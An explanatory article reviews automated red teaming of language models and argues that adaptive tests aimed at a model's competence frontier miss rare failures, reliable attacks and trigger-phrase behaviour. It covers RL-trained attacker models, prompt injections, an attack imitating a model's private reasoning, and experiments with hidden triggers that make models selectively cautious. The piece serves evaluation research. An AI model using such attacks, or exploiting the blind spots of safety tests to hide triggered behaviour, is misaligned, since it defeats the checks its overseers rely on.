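# Adaptive difficulty targeting in automated red teaming and what it systematically misses

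## How automated red teaming chooses the difficulty of its tests

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to learn how it fails before outsiders attack it. For a language model, the attack is usually text, such as a request for help with a crime or an instruction hidden in a web page that the model will read while working for someone else. Developers first paid people to write these attacks. Because people are slow and expensive, many developers now use another language model to write them, which is called automated red teaming.

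Testers learn little about how a model compares with others from a request it always refuses or an attack that always succeeds. Some automated red teaming systems therefore use difficulty targeting, which means looking for tests on which the model behaves acceptably about half the time. This greatly reduces the amount of testing, but most possible tests never run, and some of those might have exposed serious failures.

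### One round of testing

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues built a loop that later systems have extended. A generator model writes a test, the target model being tested replies, and a judge decides whether the reply is acceptable. In this study, each test was a single question, the target was a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model, and the judge was a smaller classifier they had trained to recognise offensive replies. For the first batch, they gave the generator only the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and sampled continuations until they had half a million different questions. The chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of them (3.7%).

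The results then shape the next items. Perez and colleagues tried putting questions that had caused failures into the generator's prompt as examples, fine-tuning the generator on such questions, and training it with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. A generator trained this way to cause failures is called an attacker. With only a light penalty for drifting from its starting point, the attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible.

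Later systems keep these steps but make each one more complicated. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, attack the filters around a financial-services model in rounds of 48 attempts, twelve for each of four goals. Their judge gives every response a compliance score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.25 counts as a break, and the attacker's reward is one minus the score. Training makes an attempt more likely if it earned more than the average for its goal, and less likely if it earned less. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the judge uses a rubric written for each goal, and the reward takes one of three values. In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's attacker, also called GPT-Red, has more freedom because it can try drafts on the target, read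 the results and revise before it submits a final attack. Automatic checks then give zero reward to an attack that breaks the rules of the exercise.

All later steps depend on the judge's verdicts. Liu and colleagues used Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model, as their judge and found cases in which it recorded a policy violation that the response had not committed. Such errors can also distort the measured difficulty. If a judge gives inconsistent verdicts on a borderline reply, the test will show a pass rate near one half even when the target's behaviour never changes.

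### Finding failures, measuring safety, making training data

Researchers run this loop for different purposes, and often for several at once. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic said its early work aimed to discover, measure and reduce harmful outputs simultaneously. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for red teaming systematic enough to compare models and adaptive enough to find failures that static tests miss. These purposes call for items of different difficulty. The key quantity is the pass probability, p, which is the chance that the target responds acceptably to an item when someone tries it repeatedly.

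Anyone who wants to find failures wants p as low as possible. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes the aim of automated red teaming as generating many examples in which an AI behaves incorrectly. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) reward their attacker for succeeding and for differing from its own past attempts, so that it does not keep repeating one kind of attack. All else equal, an attack that works every time earns a higher reward than one that works half the time, so the reward does not favour a p of one half.

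A failure rate over a fixed set of requests, such as the 3.7% above, is already a measurement, but fixed sets become less informative as models improve. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that 67 of 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of a set of 1,000 human-written attacks. Items that nearly every model passes do little to rank models, so people who want a ranking look instead for items with p near 0.5. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) describes Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which searches for such items by writing new ones. The search reward is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, which equals 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1, so an attack that always succeeds gets no reward.

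Items used for training must produce varied outcomes. Liu and colleagues discard any group of attempts whose scores are nearly identical, because an attacker that learns by comparing attempts can't learn from them. Suppose a judge gives only pass or fail and the target passes an item 99% of the time. The target will then pass all twelve attempts in about 89% of groups, and the attacker will learn nothing from those groups. If the target passes half the time, all twelve results will match in only about one group in 2,000. Graded scores loosen this requirement, since two failed attacks can still differ in how close they came to succeeding. The range of useful items is therefore wider for training than for measurement.

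The useful range also moves as the models learn. Wallace and colleagues train GPT-Red and a population of targets against one another. They reward the attacker for causing valid failures and the targets for resisting attacks and finishing their original task. The attacker's success rate dips when the targets learn to stop one kind of attack, and the attacker then moves on to another. The training sets no target value of p, but competition between the attacker and the targets tends to keep the items from becoming trivial. When training GPT-5.6, the same team sorted one set of attacks by success rate, trained on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for evaluation to see whether robustness would carry over to stronger attacks.

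A target model's competence frontier is the set of test items it has about a one-half chance of passing. Only tests meant to measure the model or produce training data aim for this frontier by design. A search for failures may cross it but has no reason to stop there. A high attack success rate may therefore reflect the attacker's skill more than how the model ranks against others, and a test can rank models precisely without searching for their worst behaviour.

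### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Perez and colleagues used "difficulty" to mean the likelihood that a question draws out harmful text. That is a fact about a question and one particular chatbot. Comparing models takes a notion of difficulty that belongs to the item itself, and for this researchers have borrowed item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that psychologists and educational testers developed for examinations. IRT gives each test-taker an ability and each item a difficulty, and places both on the same scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, the pass probability is:

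p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The probability of a pass, p, depends only on the gap between the target's ability and the item's difficulty. This gap is measured in logits, and each additional logit of ability multiplies the odds of a pass by about 2.7. When ability and difficulty are equal, p is 50%. It rises to 73%, 88% and 95% when ability is one, two and three logits above difficulty, and falls to 27%, 12% and 5% when ability is below difficulty by the same amounts. The target's easy side consists of items far below its ability, which it almost always passes, and its hard side consists of items far above its ability, which it almost always fails.

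The Rasch model assumes that all items separate strong test-takers from weak ones equally sharply. The two-parameter model drops this assumption and gives each item a discrimination, a:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Raising an item's discrimination from 1 to 2 increases the pass rate of a target one logit above the item's difficulty from 73% to 88%, and reduces the pass rate of a target one logit below it from 27% to 12%. The higher the discrimination, the more abruptly the pass rate rises from near 0% to near 100% as the target's ability passes the item's difficulty.

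Researchers disagree about whether the Rasch model or the two-parameter model better suits safety tests. Wang and colleagues prefer Rasch because its difficulties should stay comparable, up to a constant shift, when a different set of language models supplies the reference data. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted both to the responses of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Discrimination varied by roughly a factor of ten within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected Rasch's assumption of equal discrimination on all eight. On that evidence, the two-parameter model describes safety items better, though its difficulties are less comparable across sets of reference models.

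Either case first requires calibration, which means estimating the item parameters from the responses of a reference group. The meaning of p depends on how those responses are collected. Wang and colleagues run each item 40 times on each of nine models, so their p is how often one model passes on repeated tries. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collect one response per model and item, with the sampling randomness set to zero, so their fitted p is closer to the share of equally able models that pass. An item can have a p of one half in this second sense even if each model always passes it or always fails it.

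The case for aiming at the frontier rests on a quantity called Fisher information, which measures how much one response narrows the estimate of ability. In the two-parameter model it is:

information = a² × p × (1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, which fits the intuition that we learn little from a predictable response. Discrimination is squared, so doubling it quadruples the information at a given p. An item with a discrimination of 2 and a p of 0.9 provides 0.36 units of information, more than the 0.25 provided by an item with a discrimination of 1 exactly at the frontier. A procedure that maximises information will therefore sometimes choose a more discriminating item away from the frontier.

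### An adaptive test of four items

Adaptive testing applies this formula repeatedly. In the version Spagliardi and colleagues use, the ability estimate starts at zero. The program selects the unused item with the most information at the current estimate, records whether the target passes, and updates the estimate. It repeats these steps until it reaches its item limit.

In a hypothetical refusal test, every item has a discrimination of 1, and a pass means the target refuses a harmful request. After each response, the ability estimate is the most probable value given the responses so far and a starting assumption that abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimate ability this way.

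| Item | Difficulty | Predicted p | Response | New ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.50 | refuses (pass) | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | refuses (pass) | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.51 | complies (fail) | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.49 | refuses (pass) | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The target refuses the first two requests, and each refusal raises the estimate, so the next item is harder. It then complies with the third request, which lowers the estimate, so the fourth item is easier than the third. The changes in the estimate shrink as evidence accumulates, from 0.40 after the first response to 0.26 after the last. After four responses the standard error is still 0.71, so the true ability could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.7 to 2.1. Real tests use more items, but sometimes not many more. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that around ten adaptively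 chosen items gave good estimates of a model's full score on several benchmarks.

The predicted p stayed between 0.49 and 0.51. The formula gives this target a 98% chance of passing an item with a difficulty of −3 and a 4% chance of passing one with a difficulty of 4. Both figures are extrapolations, because the target has not responded to any item nearly that easy or that hard.

### Where failures can go unseen

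How much that extrapolation matters depends on what a pass means. In a refusal test, a pass is safe behaviour. In a test of dangerous capability, a pass normally means skill, such as correctly answering a biology question that would help someone build a weapon, so higher ability means a less safe model. Some researchers reverse the scoring to avoid this. Spagliardi and colleagues count a correct answer in their bioweapons-knowledge test as unsafe, so that a higher score always means a safer model. In a test of over-refusal, a pass means answering a harmless request that looks harmful. A model that refused everything would score zero on this test but get full marks on a refusal test.

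On the easy side of a refusal test, the model rarely fails, but the failures add up because the requests are common. A model that refuses 98% of such requests would comply with about 20,000 out of a million. Failure rates for current models can be far lower. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of its automated attacker, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05%, or one in 2,000, of the attacker's direct prompt injections, which are attempts in the user's own message to override the developer's instructions. That average could mean that a few injections work every time or that many work very occasionally, and the two cases would need different fixes. In a test of dangerous capability, where a pass means skill, the easy side holds the harmful tasks that the model can already do reliably. An adaptive test may skip these tasks on its way to harder ones, even though their danger is obvious to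 anyone who runs them.

The hard side of a refusal test contains the attacks that nearly always work. An early version of GPT-Red found one class of these attacks, which uses text that imitates the target's own private reasoning, and OpenAI reports success rates above 95% against GPT-5.1. A search that kept only attacks with success rates near one half would discard these when testing that model, even though they are what an intruder would want. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the hard side contains tasks that the model almost always fails, and the concern is that it occasionally succeeds. Someone who can retry a task 300 times, with a 1% chance of success each time, has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent.

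Other failures don't correspond to any level of difficulty. A model might refuse harmful requests of every difficulty unless they contain a particular phrase, and then comply with all of them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested a milder version of this. They used hidden instructions to make models extremely cautious, either on every item, only when a trigger phrase appeared, or only in the model's weakest category of harm. Caution on every item raised the median ability estimate by 1.69 logits, while the selective versions raised it by only 0.24 to 0.35. The comparison is imperfect because their triggers made models look safer, while the trigger in the first example would make a model less safe. Still, the selective shifts are less than half the standard error left after the four-item test above. More items at the frontier would reduce that error, but they would expose the trigger only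 if one of them happened to contain the phrase.

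## Systems that write safety tests at the frontier

Whether an adaptive test ever contains a particular trigger phrase depends on where its items come from. A fixed bank contains only what someone put there, and it runs short of items near the frontier as models improve. Three recent systems instead write new items to a chosen difficulty. The hard part is estimating an item's difficulty without running it many times. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation tries candidate items on the target model and keeps those the model passes about half the time. SecProbe, which tests coding agents, predicts difficulty from the settings it uses to build a task. A question generator from 2025 predicts difficulty from the wording of the question.

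### A scale built from nine reference models

Wang and colleagues apply Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, released in May 2026, to four behaviours: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look harmful, following instructions that a program can check, and resisting sycophancy, which here means sticking to a correct fact while a user insists on a false one. Each behaviour has its own test items and ability scale, so a model gets four scores and no overall score.

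Every item starts from a plain request, such as a harmful question or a short writing task. The system can add up to three "skills", which are changes that make the request harder to handle well, such as a fictional setting, a length limit or a persuasive rebuttal. For harmful requests, the system has 875 plain requests and 397 skills, so each request can be combined with about ten million different sets of three skills. A language model blends the request and the skills into one natural message, and another language model judges the reply. For instruction following, a fixed template combines them instead, and a program judges the reply.

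To build the scale, Wang and colleagues randomly combined requests and skills into 500 items per category. They ran these on nine open-weight reference models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters, and planned 40 runs per model and item to distinguish chance results from wrong predictions. If the Rasch model predicts a 50% pass rate, a single failure can't show whether the prediction was wrong, but only 8 passes in 40 runs would mean it almost certainly was. The full design would take 180,000 responses per category, so the program first runs each item 14 times per model and drops it if no reference model gives a mix of passes and failures. This reduced the number of runs by an average of 15%.

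A filter then admits an item to the bank only if at least one reference model passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. This removes items that every model nearly always passes, items that every model nearly always fails, and items that some models nearly always pass and the rest nearly always fail. Wang and colleagues give the example of an item that eight models always pass and one always fails. They drop it because no model is near its own frontier, so the item contributes no Fisher information, even though its average pass rate of 89% looks usable. For someone looking for failures, the same item would be a discovery, because it exposes a complete weakness in one model that the other eight do not share.

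The filter kept 293 of the 500 harmful-request items, 299 of the over-refusal items, 183 of the instruction-following items and 416 of the sycophancy items. The 293 harmful-request items hold 92% of the information in the original 500. Attacks that succeeded against all nine models count as zero information, so the 92% figure does not show how many of the 207 removed items were such attacks.

### Searching near one half

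When a model falls outside the range the bank covers, the system searches in rounds for new items by running candidates on that model.

1. The program picks a plain request by Thompson sampling. It draws a random score for each request from a distribution based on the rewards that request has earned so far, and takes the highest. Requests with good records usually win, but little-tried ones still get a turn.
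2. It picks how many skills to add, from none to three, and chooses compatible skills by the same kind of sampling. Early rounds mostly use the plain request.
3. It runs the resulting item on the target 14 times. If the target passes fewer than five or more than nine of these, the item earns nothing and the program discards it.
4. Otherwise it runs the item 26 more times and computes the reward, which peaks at a pass rate of one half. It keeps the item if the target passed between 40% and 60% of all 40 runs, or between 45% and 55% for instruction following.
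5. It credits the reward to the request and splits it among the skills. If the item was too easy, the program shifts towards adding more skills in later rounds. If it was too hard, the program shifts towards fewer.

The search stops once it has 50 items, after 1,000 rounds, or after 200 rounds without a new item. Steps 3 and 5 separate it from an ordinary search for attacks. A combination of skills that breaks the target almost every time counts as an overshoot, and the program moves on to milder combinations.

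Wang and colleagues checked the search by running it against each of the nine reference models, then giving all the items it found to all nine models and estimating the items' difficulties from the pooled responses. If the search works, the Rasch formula should predict a pass probability near one half for each model on the items found for it. The average prediction fell between 0.4 and 0.6 in 29 of the 36 combinations of model and category. Stronger models also received harder items, with rank correlations between ability and average item difficulty of 0.90 to 0.97. The correlations were still 0.82 to 0.97 when each item's difficulty was estimated only from the eight models it was not written for, so they do not come only from how the search chose its items. Predictions for single items were less accurate, with a typical gap between predicted and observed pass rates of 0.14 to 0.34, compared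 with the roughly 0.08 that chance alone would produce with 40 runs.

The largest deviation was 0.83, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on harmful requests, followed by 0.71 for Mistral-Nemo-12B. The 0.83 is the pass rate predicted from the model's overall score, not the rate observed in the search, which kept an item only if the model passed it about half the time in actual runs. The model therefore fails about half the time on requests that, based on its score, it should handle safely five times out of six. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a poor fit of the Rasch model in extreme cases. We would also expect this result if the DeepSeek model had weak spots of its own that a single ability score cannot describe. In that case, the search found the weak spots because it ran the target model itself, and the items were then rated easy based on other models' responses.

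### How steady the scale is

Because nine models are a small reference group, Wang and colleagues re-estimated the item difficulties with each model removed in turn. Depending on the category, the median shift was 0.08 to 0.12 logits and the 95th-percentile shift was 0.34 to 0.52. The median shifts were 2.5 to 3.6 times as large as in data simulated from the fitted Rasch model. This suggests that the Rasch model, which assigns one ability to each tested model and one difficulty to each item, does not fully describe the real responses. Several separate abilities might explain the difference, but the experiment cannot show that they do.

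A few items moved much further, with the largest shift in each category between 10 and 14 logits. Ten logits is roughly the distance between an item that a model passes 1% of the time and one that it passes 99% of the time. The removed model's ability estimate never changed by more than 0.08 logits, because it pools responses to hundreds of items. The scale can therefore rank models reliably even when the difficulty label on an individual item is badly wrong.

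More flexible statistical models did not help much. The two-parameter model predicted withheld responses worse than the Rasch model in all four categories. A three-parameter model, which also allows for lucky passes, did better only on harmful requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data favoured the two-parameter model, but they tested far more models. Nine may be too few to estimate each item's discrimination, in which case the two results are compatible.

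For a harder check, Wang and colleagues used five models that took no part in the calibration, from families missing from the reference group. The adaptive test starts with five items spread across the difficulty range, then selects items by information, and stops when the ability estimate settles or after about 50 items. When a model's ability lay inside the reference range, the adaptive estimate differed from the full-bank estimate by 0.13 to 0.24 logits, depending on the category. Outside the range, the difference rose to 0.74 for harmful requests and 0.71 for sycophancy.

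For models outside the range, the search writes about 50 new items. All nine reference models then answer them, which costs up to 18,000 responses, and this places the new items on the existing scale. Wang and colleagues completed this step in six cases:

| Model and category | Reference range | Adaptive test | Full bank | Adaptive test plus new items | Full bank plus new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
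| Falcon-H1R-7B, harmful requests | −0.76 to 1.05 | 4.91 | 3.60 | 3.12 | 3.28 |
| phi-4, harmful requests | −0.76 to 1.05 | 2.76 | 2.19 | 2.80 | 2.26 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, harmful requests | −0.76 to 1.05 | 2.11 | 1.78 | 2.01 | 1.79 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B, over-refusal | −1.27 to 0.81 | −1.81 | −2.20 | −2.34 | −2.22 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B, instruction following | −1.25 to 0.96 | 1.28 | 1.38 | 1.99 | 1.76 |
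| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, sycophancy | −2.44 to 2.18 | 1.78 | 3.13 | 2.35 | 2.96 |

The first adaptive test made Falcon-H1R-7B look considerably safer than it was. The test's ability estimate of 4.91 implies that the model fails 0.7% of the time on a harmful request that an average reference model refuses half the time. The comparison estimate of 3.60 implies a failure rate of 2.7%, almost four times as high. Adding items closer to the model's real frontier corrected most of the error, and the two estimates then implied failure rates of 4.2% and 3.6% on the same request.

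The correction was weaker elsewhere. For phi-4 on harmful requests, the two estimates were still 0.54 logits apart after the new items were added, more than ten times the larger of their standard errors. Those standard errors are calculated as if every item's difficulty were exactly right, which the leave-one-out results give good reason to doubt. The rule for starting a search can also miss models that need one, because it applies only when the adaptive estimate is more than half a logit outside the reference range. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is well outside the range for sycophancy according to the full bank, at 3.13, but its final adaptive estimate of 1.78 is inside, so the rule would not trigger a search for new items.

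All of this depends on the judge. Running an item 40 times averages out the judge's random errors but not its consistent ones, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They expect a consistent bias to move a whole category up or down by a constant, which would not change the ranking of models. That holds only if the judge errs equally on every kind of item. A judge that tends to miss harmful content in fiction would make fictional items look easier than they are, and the search would add more skills to compensate.

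### SecProbe: building tasks where information is short

Searching by trial suits short messages better than large software projects, where each attempt can take an agent up to two hours. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent a working software project with hidden vulnerabilities, which the agent must find and repair without breaking anything else. The test measures skill at defence, and an agent fails when it leaves a security hole in place.

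The first batch contains 150 varied tasks. Twelve agents attempt them, made by combining six language models with two harnesses, the software that lets a model run commands and edit files. The system fits a two-parameter model to the results, then works out where on the ability scale it most needs new tasks, using an information-gap score:

gap at an ability level = share of agents near that level / information from existing tasks at that level

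An agent counts as near a level if its ability is within half a logit of it. Because abilities are uncertain, the share of nearby agents is an expected value. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Suppose six of the twelve agents have abilities near 0, where existing tasks supply 20 units of information. The gap there is 0.5/20, or 0.025. Two agents are near 2, where the tasks supply only 2 units, so the gap is 0.17/2, or about 0.083. At 4 the tasks supply almost no information, but no agent is nearby, so the gap is zero. The next batch will therefore aim at a difficulty of 2, where the gap is largest. A level where the tasks supply almost no information gets no new tasks until some agent's ability comes close to it.

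The system next looks for suitable tasks in its pool. If it finds none, it picks the build settings whose predicted difficulty and discrimination come closest to the target. These settings cover the type of vulnerability, the kind of software, the size of the project, the number of vulnerabilities and the depth of the tests. Five language-model agents then research the weakness, design an application, plan the tests, write the code and review the result. A fixed program admits the task only if a secure reference version scores 100 out of 100 on a hidden grader and the vulnerable version works normally but scores between 15 and 75. The grader must also catch several deliberately broken copies of the secure version. The system discards any task that still fails after ten rounds of repair. Generating a task costs about $0.64. The system uses the responses to each batch to improve its predictions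 for the next.

Luo and colleagues compared SecProbe with two alternatives that started from the same 150 tasks. To shrink the largest information gap to 30% of its starting value, SecProbe needed 244 tasks, random generation needed 328, and generating the whole set in one go needed 346. Excluding the shared 150, SecProbe needed 94 new tasks, roughly half as many as the alternatives, which needed 178 and 196. The comparison somewhat favours SecProbe because the measure of success is the same gap that SecProbe is designed to reduce.

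A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers set aside three language models, built and calibrated the pool using the other six, and then measured how quickly each method of choosing tasks could estimate the new agents' abilities. They compared these estimates with each agent's estimate from all 353 tasks. Adaptive selection reached a typical error of 0.15 logits after 140 tasks, compared with 181 for random selection and 194 for a fixed order. The saving over random selection is about 23%, which is useful but smaller than the near-halving of new tasks described above. The choice of statistical model mattered little, since switching to the Rasch model preserved most of the ranking (a correlation of 0.96) and 16 of the next 20 task choices.

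The pass rates are surprisingly low for a system that aims at the agents' frontier. Across nine language models and both harnesses, the best result on the full pool was 28.33%, by GLM-5.3, and the weakest models stayed below 12%. One reason is that an agent passes only with a perfect score, and every task has at least three vulnerabilities. An agent with an independent 65% chance of repairing each vulnerability would pass only 27% of tasks with three. Average scores show more progress, rising from 44.5 for the untouched projects to between 50.9 and 76.4 after the agents worked on them.

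The other reason is that the difficulty settings are minimums. Every design must have at least 1,000 lines of code, 14 files, three vulnerabilities and two routes of attack to each vulnerability, so the system cannot write a very small task. Luo and colleagues tested the settings on 30 sets of matched tasks, each with an easy, a medium and a hard version. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 44.0% of its attempts on the easy versions, 27.3% on the medium ones and 13.3% on the hard ones. The settings changed difficulty in the intended direction on average, but only 22 of the 30 sets came out in the right order. Even the easy versions were on the hard side of the frontier for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest agents tested.

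Security experts examined 100 repairs that had passed the tests and judged 8 of them incomplete. One incomplete repair restricted which files a program could reach but still let some unregistered users read a protected file. If 8% of GLM-5.3's passes were also incomplete, its true success rate would be about 26%. An error of that size would not change the ranking if it affected all agents equally. It is a more serious problem for anyone using the results to find failures, because the eight incomplete repairs were recorded as successes.

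### Predicting difficulty from a question's wording

SecProbe still has to run each new task on a group of agents to determine its difficulty. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) try to skip that step in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*. They point out that testers cannot compare two models by their attack success rates if the attacker adjusted the difficulty to each model. A common difficulty scale solves this, but calibrating thousands of questions takes a lot of testing.

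Their solution has two parts. The first predicts a question's difficulty from its text. It uses the language model Llama-3-8B to turn the question and a short description of its source into a list of 4,096 numbers, then applies a linear formula to them. The researchers fitted this predictor to the responses of 172 language models on 22 sets of questions. Estimates of the models' abilities based on the predicted difficulties agreed closely with those based on ordinary calibration.

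The second part is a generator that takes a description of a question set and a target difficulty, and writes a matching question. Truong and colleagues first trained another Llama model on existing questions labelled with their predicted difficulties. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model more the closer a new question's predicted difficulty came to the target. To produce a question, the generator writes 64 candidates and the system keeps the one closest to the target. The gap between predicted and target difficulty averaged 0.12 logits on the training set and 0.15 on the test set, nearly ten times smaller than without the reinforcement learning.

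These errors measure the distance between the target difficulty and the predictor's estimate, without any language model having to answer the question. Training against the predictor and then using it to choose the best of 64 candidates also favours questions whose difficulty it wrongly places near the target. This matters most for very easy or very hard targets, where few real questions exist to constrain the predictor. The error in real difficulty is therefore probably larger than 0.15 logits, and SecProbe's matched tasks show that requested and measured difficulty can correspond only loosely.

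Truong and colleagues collected real responses for AIR-Bench, a set of safety questions based on government regulations and company policies. They generated two new sets of 1,000 questions, one with a Llama generator and one with a Mistral generator, and gave the original and generated questions to 35 language models. GPT-4 judged whether each reply complied with the unsafe request. For the 27 models used in calibration, ability estimates from the original questions correlated at 0.96 with estimates from the original and generated questions combined. This is a weak test because both estimates use the original questions.

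For the other eight models, estimates from the generated questions alone correlated at 0.81 with estimates from the original ones, which is better evidence that the two sets measure something similar. With only eight models, though, this result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.96. The correlation also doesn't show that the generator hit its difficulty targets. If every generated question were a full logit easier than requested, the models would keep the same order and the correlation would not change.

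The researchers also simulated adaptive testing with a large bank of AIR-Bench questions. The test reached a reliability of 95% after 31 questions, meaning that 95% of the variation in the estimates reflected real differences between test-takers. Across all the question sets, adaptive testing needed 53% fewer questions on average than random selection. A small bank did not reach the same reliability with the same number of questions, which is the main argument for having a generator. But the 200 test-takers were simulated, and their chance of passing followed the Rasch formula exactly. None of them could have a trigger phrase or a weakness that the others didn't share, so the simulation only shows how fast adaptive testing works when such failures do not exist.

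### What each design cannot produce

The generator in these systems is essentially given a target difficulty, sometimes with a topic or target discrimination. A tester cannot use this instruction to request a question that most models handle well but one fails badly, or a phrase that changes a model's behaviour, so such items turn up only by accident. Each design also rules out some items completely or almost completely.

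Dynamic Boundary Evaluation can write only tests that its lists of requests and skills allow, with at most three skills at a time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect larger lists to reveal frontier regions that the current ones miss. Their conversations about false facts follow scripts written in advance, because every model must face the same item for the difficulties to be comparable. The scripts therefore can't include attacks that respond to the target's last answer. Within the lists, the first 14 runs remove nearly every item with a failure rate far from one half. An attack that works 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of surviving them, and so does a request on which the target fails only 10% of the time. The random items in the bank are more varied, since only one of the nine reference models has to be near its frontier. Someone looking for failures could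 learn more from the full table of responses than from the adaptive test, which picks the items closest to a new model's estimated ability.

SecProbe plants known types of vulnerability for which it can write both a working exploit and a complete repair. It cannot test agents on weaknesses that nobody has catalogued or that have no known fix. It also cannot present a secure project that needs no changes, so it would not detect an agent that damages sound code by "repairing" it. Luo and colleagues warn that their synthetic tasks do not represent all deployed software and that success on them does not guarantee security.

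The question generator writes single questions, so it cannot produce a long conversation or a task with tools. Its predictor assigns each question one difficulty for all models and therefore cannot represent a question as dangerous for one model in particular. Before fitting the predictor, Truong and colleagues removed questions that drew identical responses from the models, including any that every model failed. A tester can still enter an extreme target difficulty, and the generator will write a question for it, but the predictor that checks the result was never trained on a question that every model failed.

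## What the mathematics says about tests far from the frontier

All three systems avoid items with extreme pass rates, based on formulas that are sound for estimating ability. A tester can also use these formulas to work out how large a failure a frontier search could miss, and what they must assume to trust the result.

### How quickly information disappears

In the Rasch model, one response provides p(1 − p) units of information, which falls quickly with distance from the frontier.

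| Distance from the frontier (logits) | Failure rate on the easy side | Information per test | Tests needed to match one frontier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.018 | 14 |
| 6.9 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 250 |

Far out on the easy side, an item's information is almost equal to its failure rate, so an item with a tenth of the failure rate gives about a tenth of the information. The hard side gives the same values, with passes and failures swapped.

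These values are averages over the two possible results. A pass on a very easy item barely moves the ability estimate, but a failure lowers it about twice as much as a failure at the frontier would. The average is tiny only because such failures are rare. A rule that chooses items by average information will therefore skip the items whose failures would be most surprising.

The table assumes that ability and difficulty fully explain the pass rate and that every item has a discrimination of 1. Higher discrimination does not make distant items more informative. An item with a discrimination of 2 provides four times as much information at the frontier as an item with a discrimination of 1, but it provides less beyond about 1.7 logits because its pass rate is close to 0% or 100%. At 4 logits it provides about a thirteenth as much.

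### A failure rate of one in 1,000 looks like zero

Suppose the target fails an item once in every 1,000 runs on average, and the runs are independent. The chance that it passes all 40 runs is 0.999^40, or 96%. The reward that Wang and colleagues use would then be zero. A single failure in 40 runs would raise the reward to only 0.05. In practice, their search would stop after 14 runs unless at least five had failed, and the chance of five or more failures is about two in a trillion.

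For an item that fails once in 1,000 runs on average, a 95% chance of seeing even one failure takes about 3,000 runs. Pooling results across items takes far fewer runs per item. If the search discards 1,000 such items after 14 runs each, its log will contain 14,000 responses and about 14 failures. Anyone who reads the log can find those failures and estimate how common they are, even though each item earned a reward of zero or close to it.

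### Ten million easy requests

Suppose a deployed model receives 10 million easy requests and fails on 0.1% of them, and receives 1,000 frontier requests and fails on half. The easy requests produce 10,000 failures and the frontier requests produce 500. The developer can run 10,000 tests, each using a request drawn at random from one of the two groups, with repeats allowed.

For estimating ability, the table above settles the matter. A frontier test is worth 250 easy ones, so all 10,000 tests should go to the frontier. For estimating the total number of failures, the best split comes from a 1934 result by the statistician Jerzy Neyman, which Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, apply to the evaluation of AI models. Each group gets tests in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of a single result:

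tests for a group ∝ N × √(p(1 − p))

Neyman's formula gives the easy requests a weight of 10,000,000 × 0.0316, or about 316,000, and the frontier requests a weight of 1,000 × 0.5, or 500. The easy requests should therefore get about 99.8% of the tests, whereas maximizing Fisher information would concentrate tests on the frontier. Both formulas contain p(1 − p), which is larger for frontier requests because their responses are less predictable. But Neyman's formula also includes the number of requests in each group, which has no bearing on ability.

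| Easy tests | Frontier tests | Standard error of ability (logits) | Standard error of total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.02 | no estimate |
| 100 | 9,900 | 0.02 | 31,600 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.03 | 4,500 |
| 9,984 | 16 | 0.27 | 3,200 |

The true total is 10,500 failures. With only 100 easy tests, there is about a nine in ten chance that they all pass, and the developer then estimates about 500 failures. In most of the remaining cases one test fails, and because it represents 100,000 requests, the estimate jumps to about 100,500. The best split, Neyman's, avoids this but makes the ability estimate more than thirteen times less precise than testing only at the frontier. Drawing requests at random from all traffic would give a standard error of about 3,240 for total failures, almost as good as Neyman's split.

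A developer who mainly wants examples of failures would choose differently. Running 10,000 frontier tests produces about 5,000 failures, although from at most 1,000 different requests, while Neyman's split produces about 18 failures. How informative a test is therefore depends on what someone wants to estimate, and a test that gives almost no information about ability can be the best one for estimating harm.

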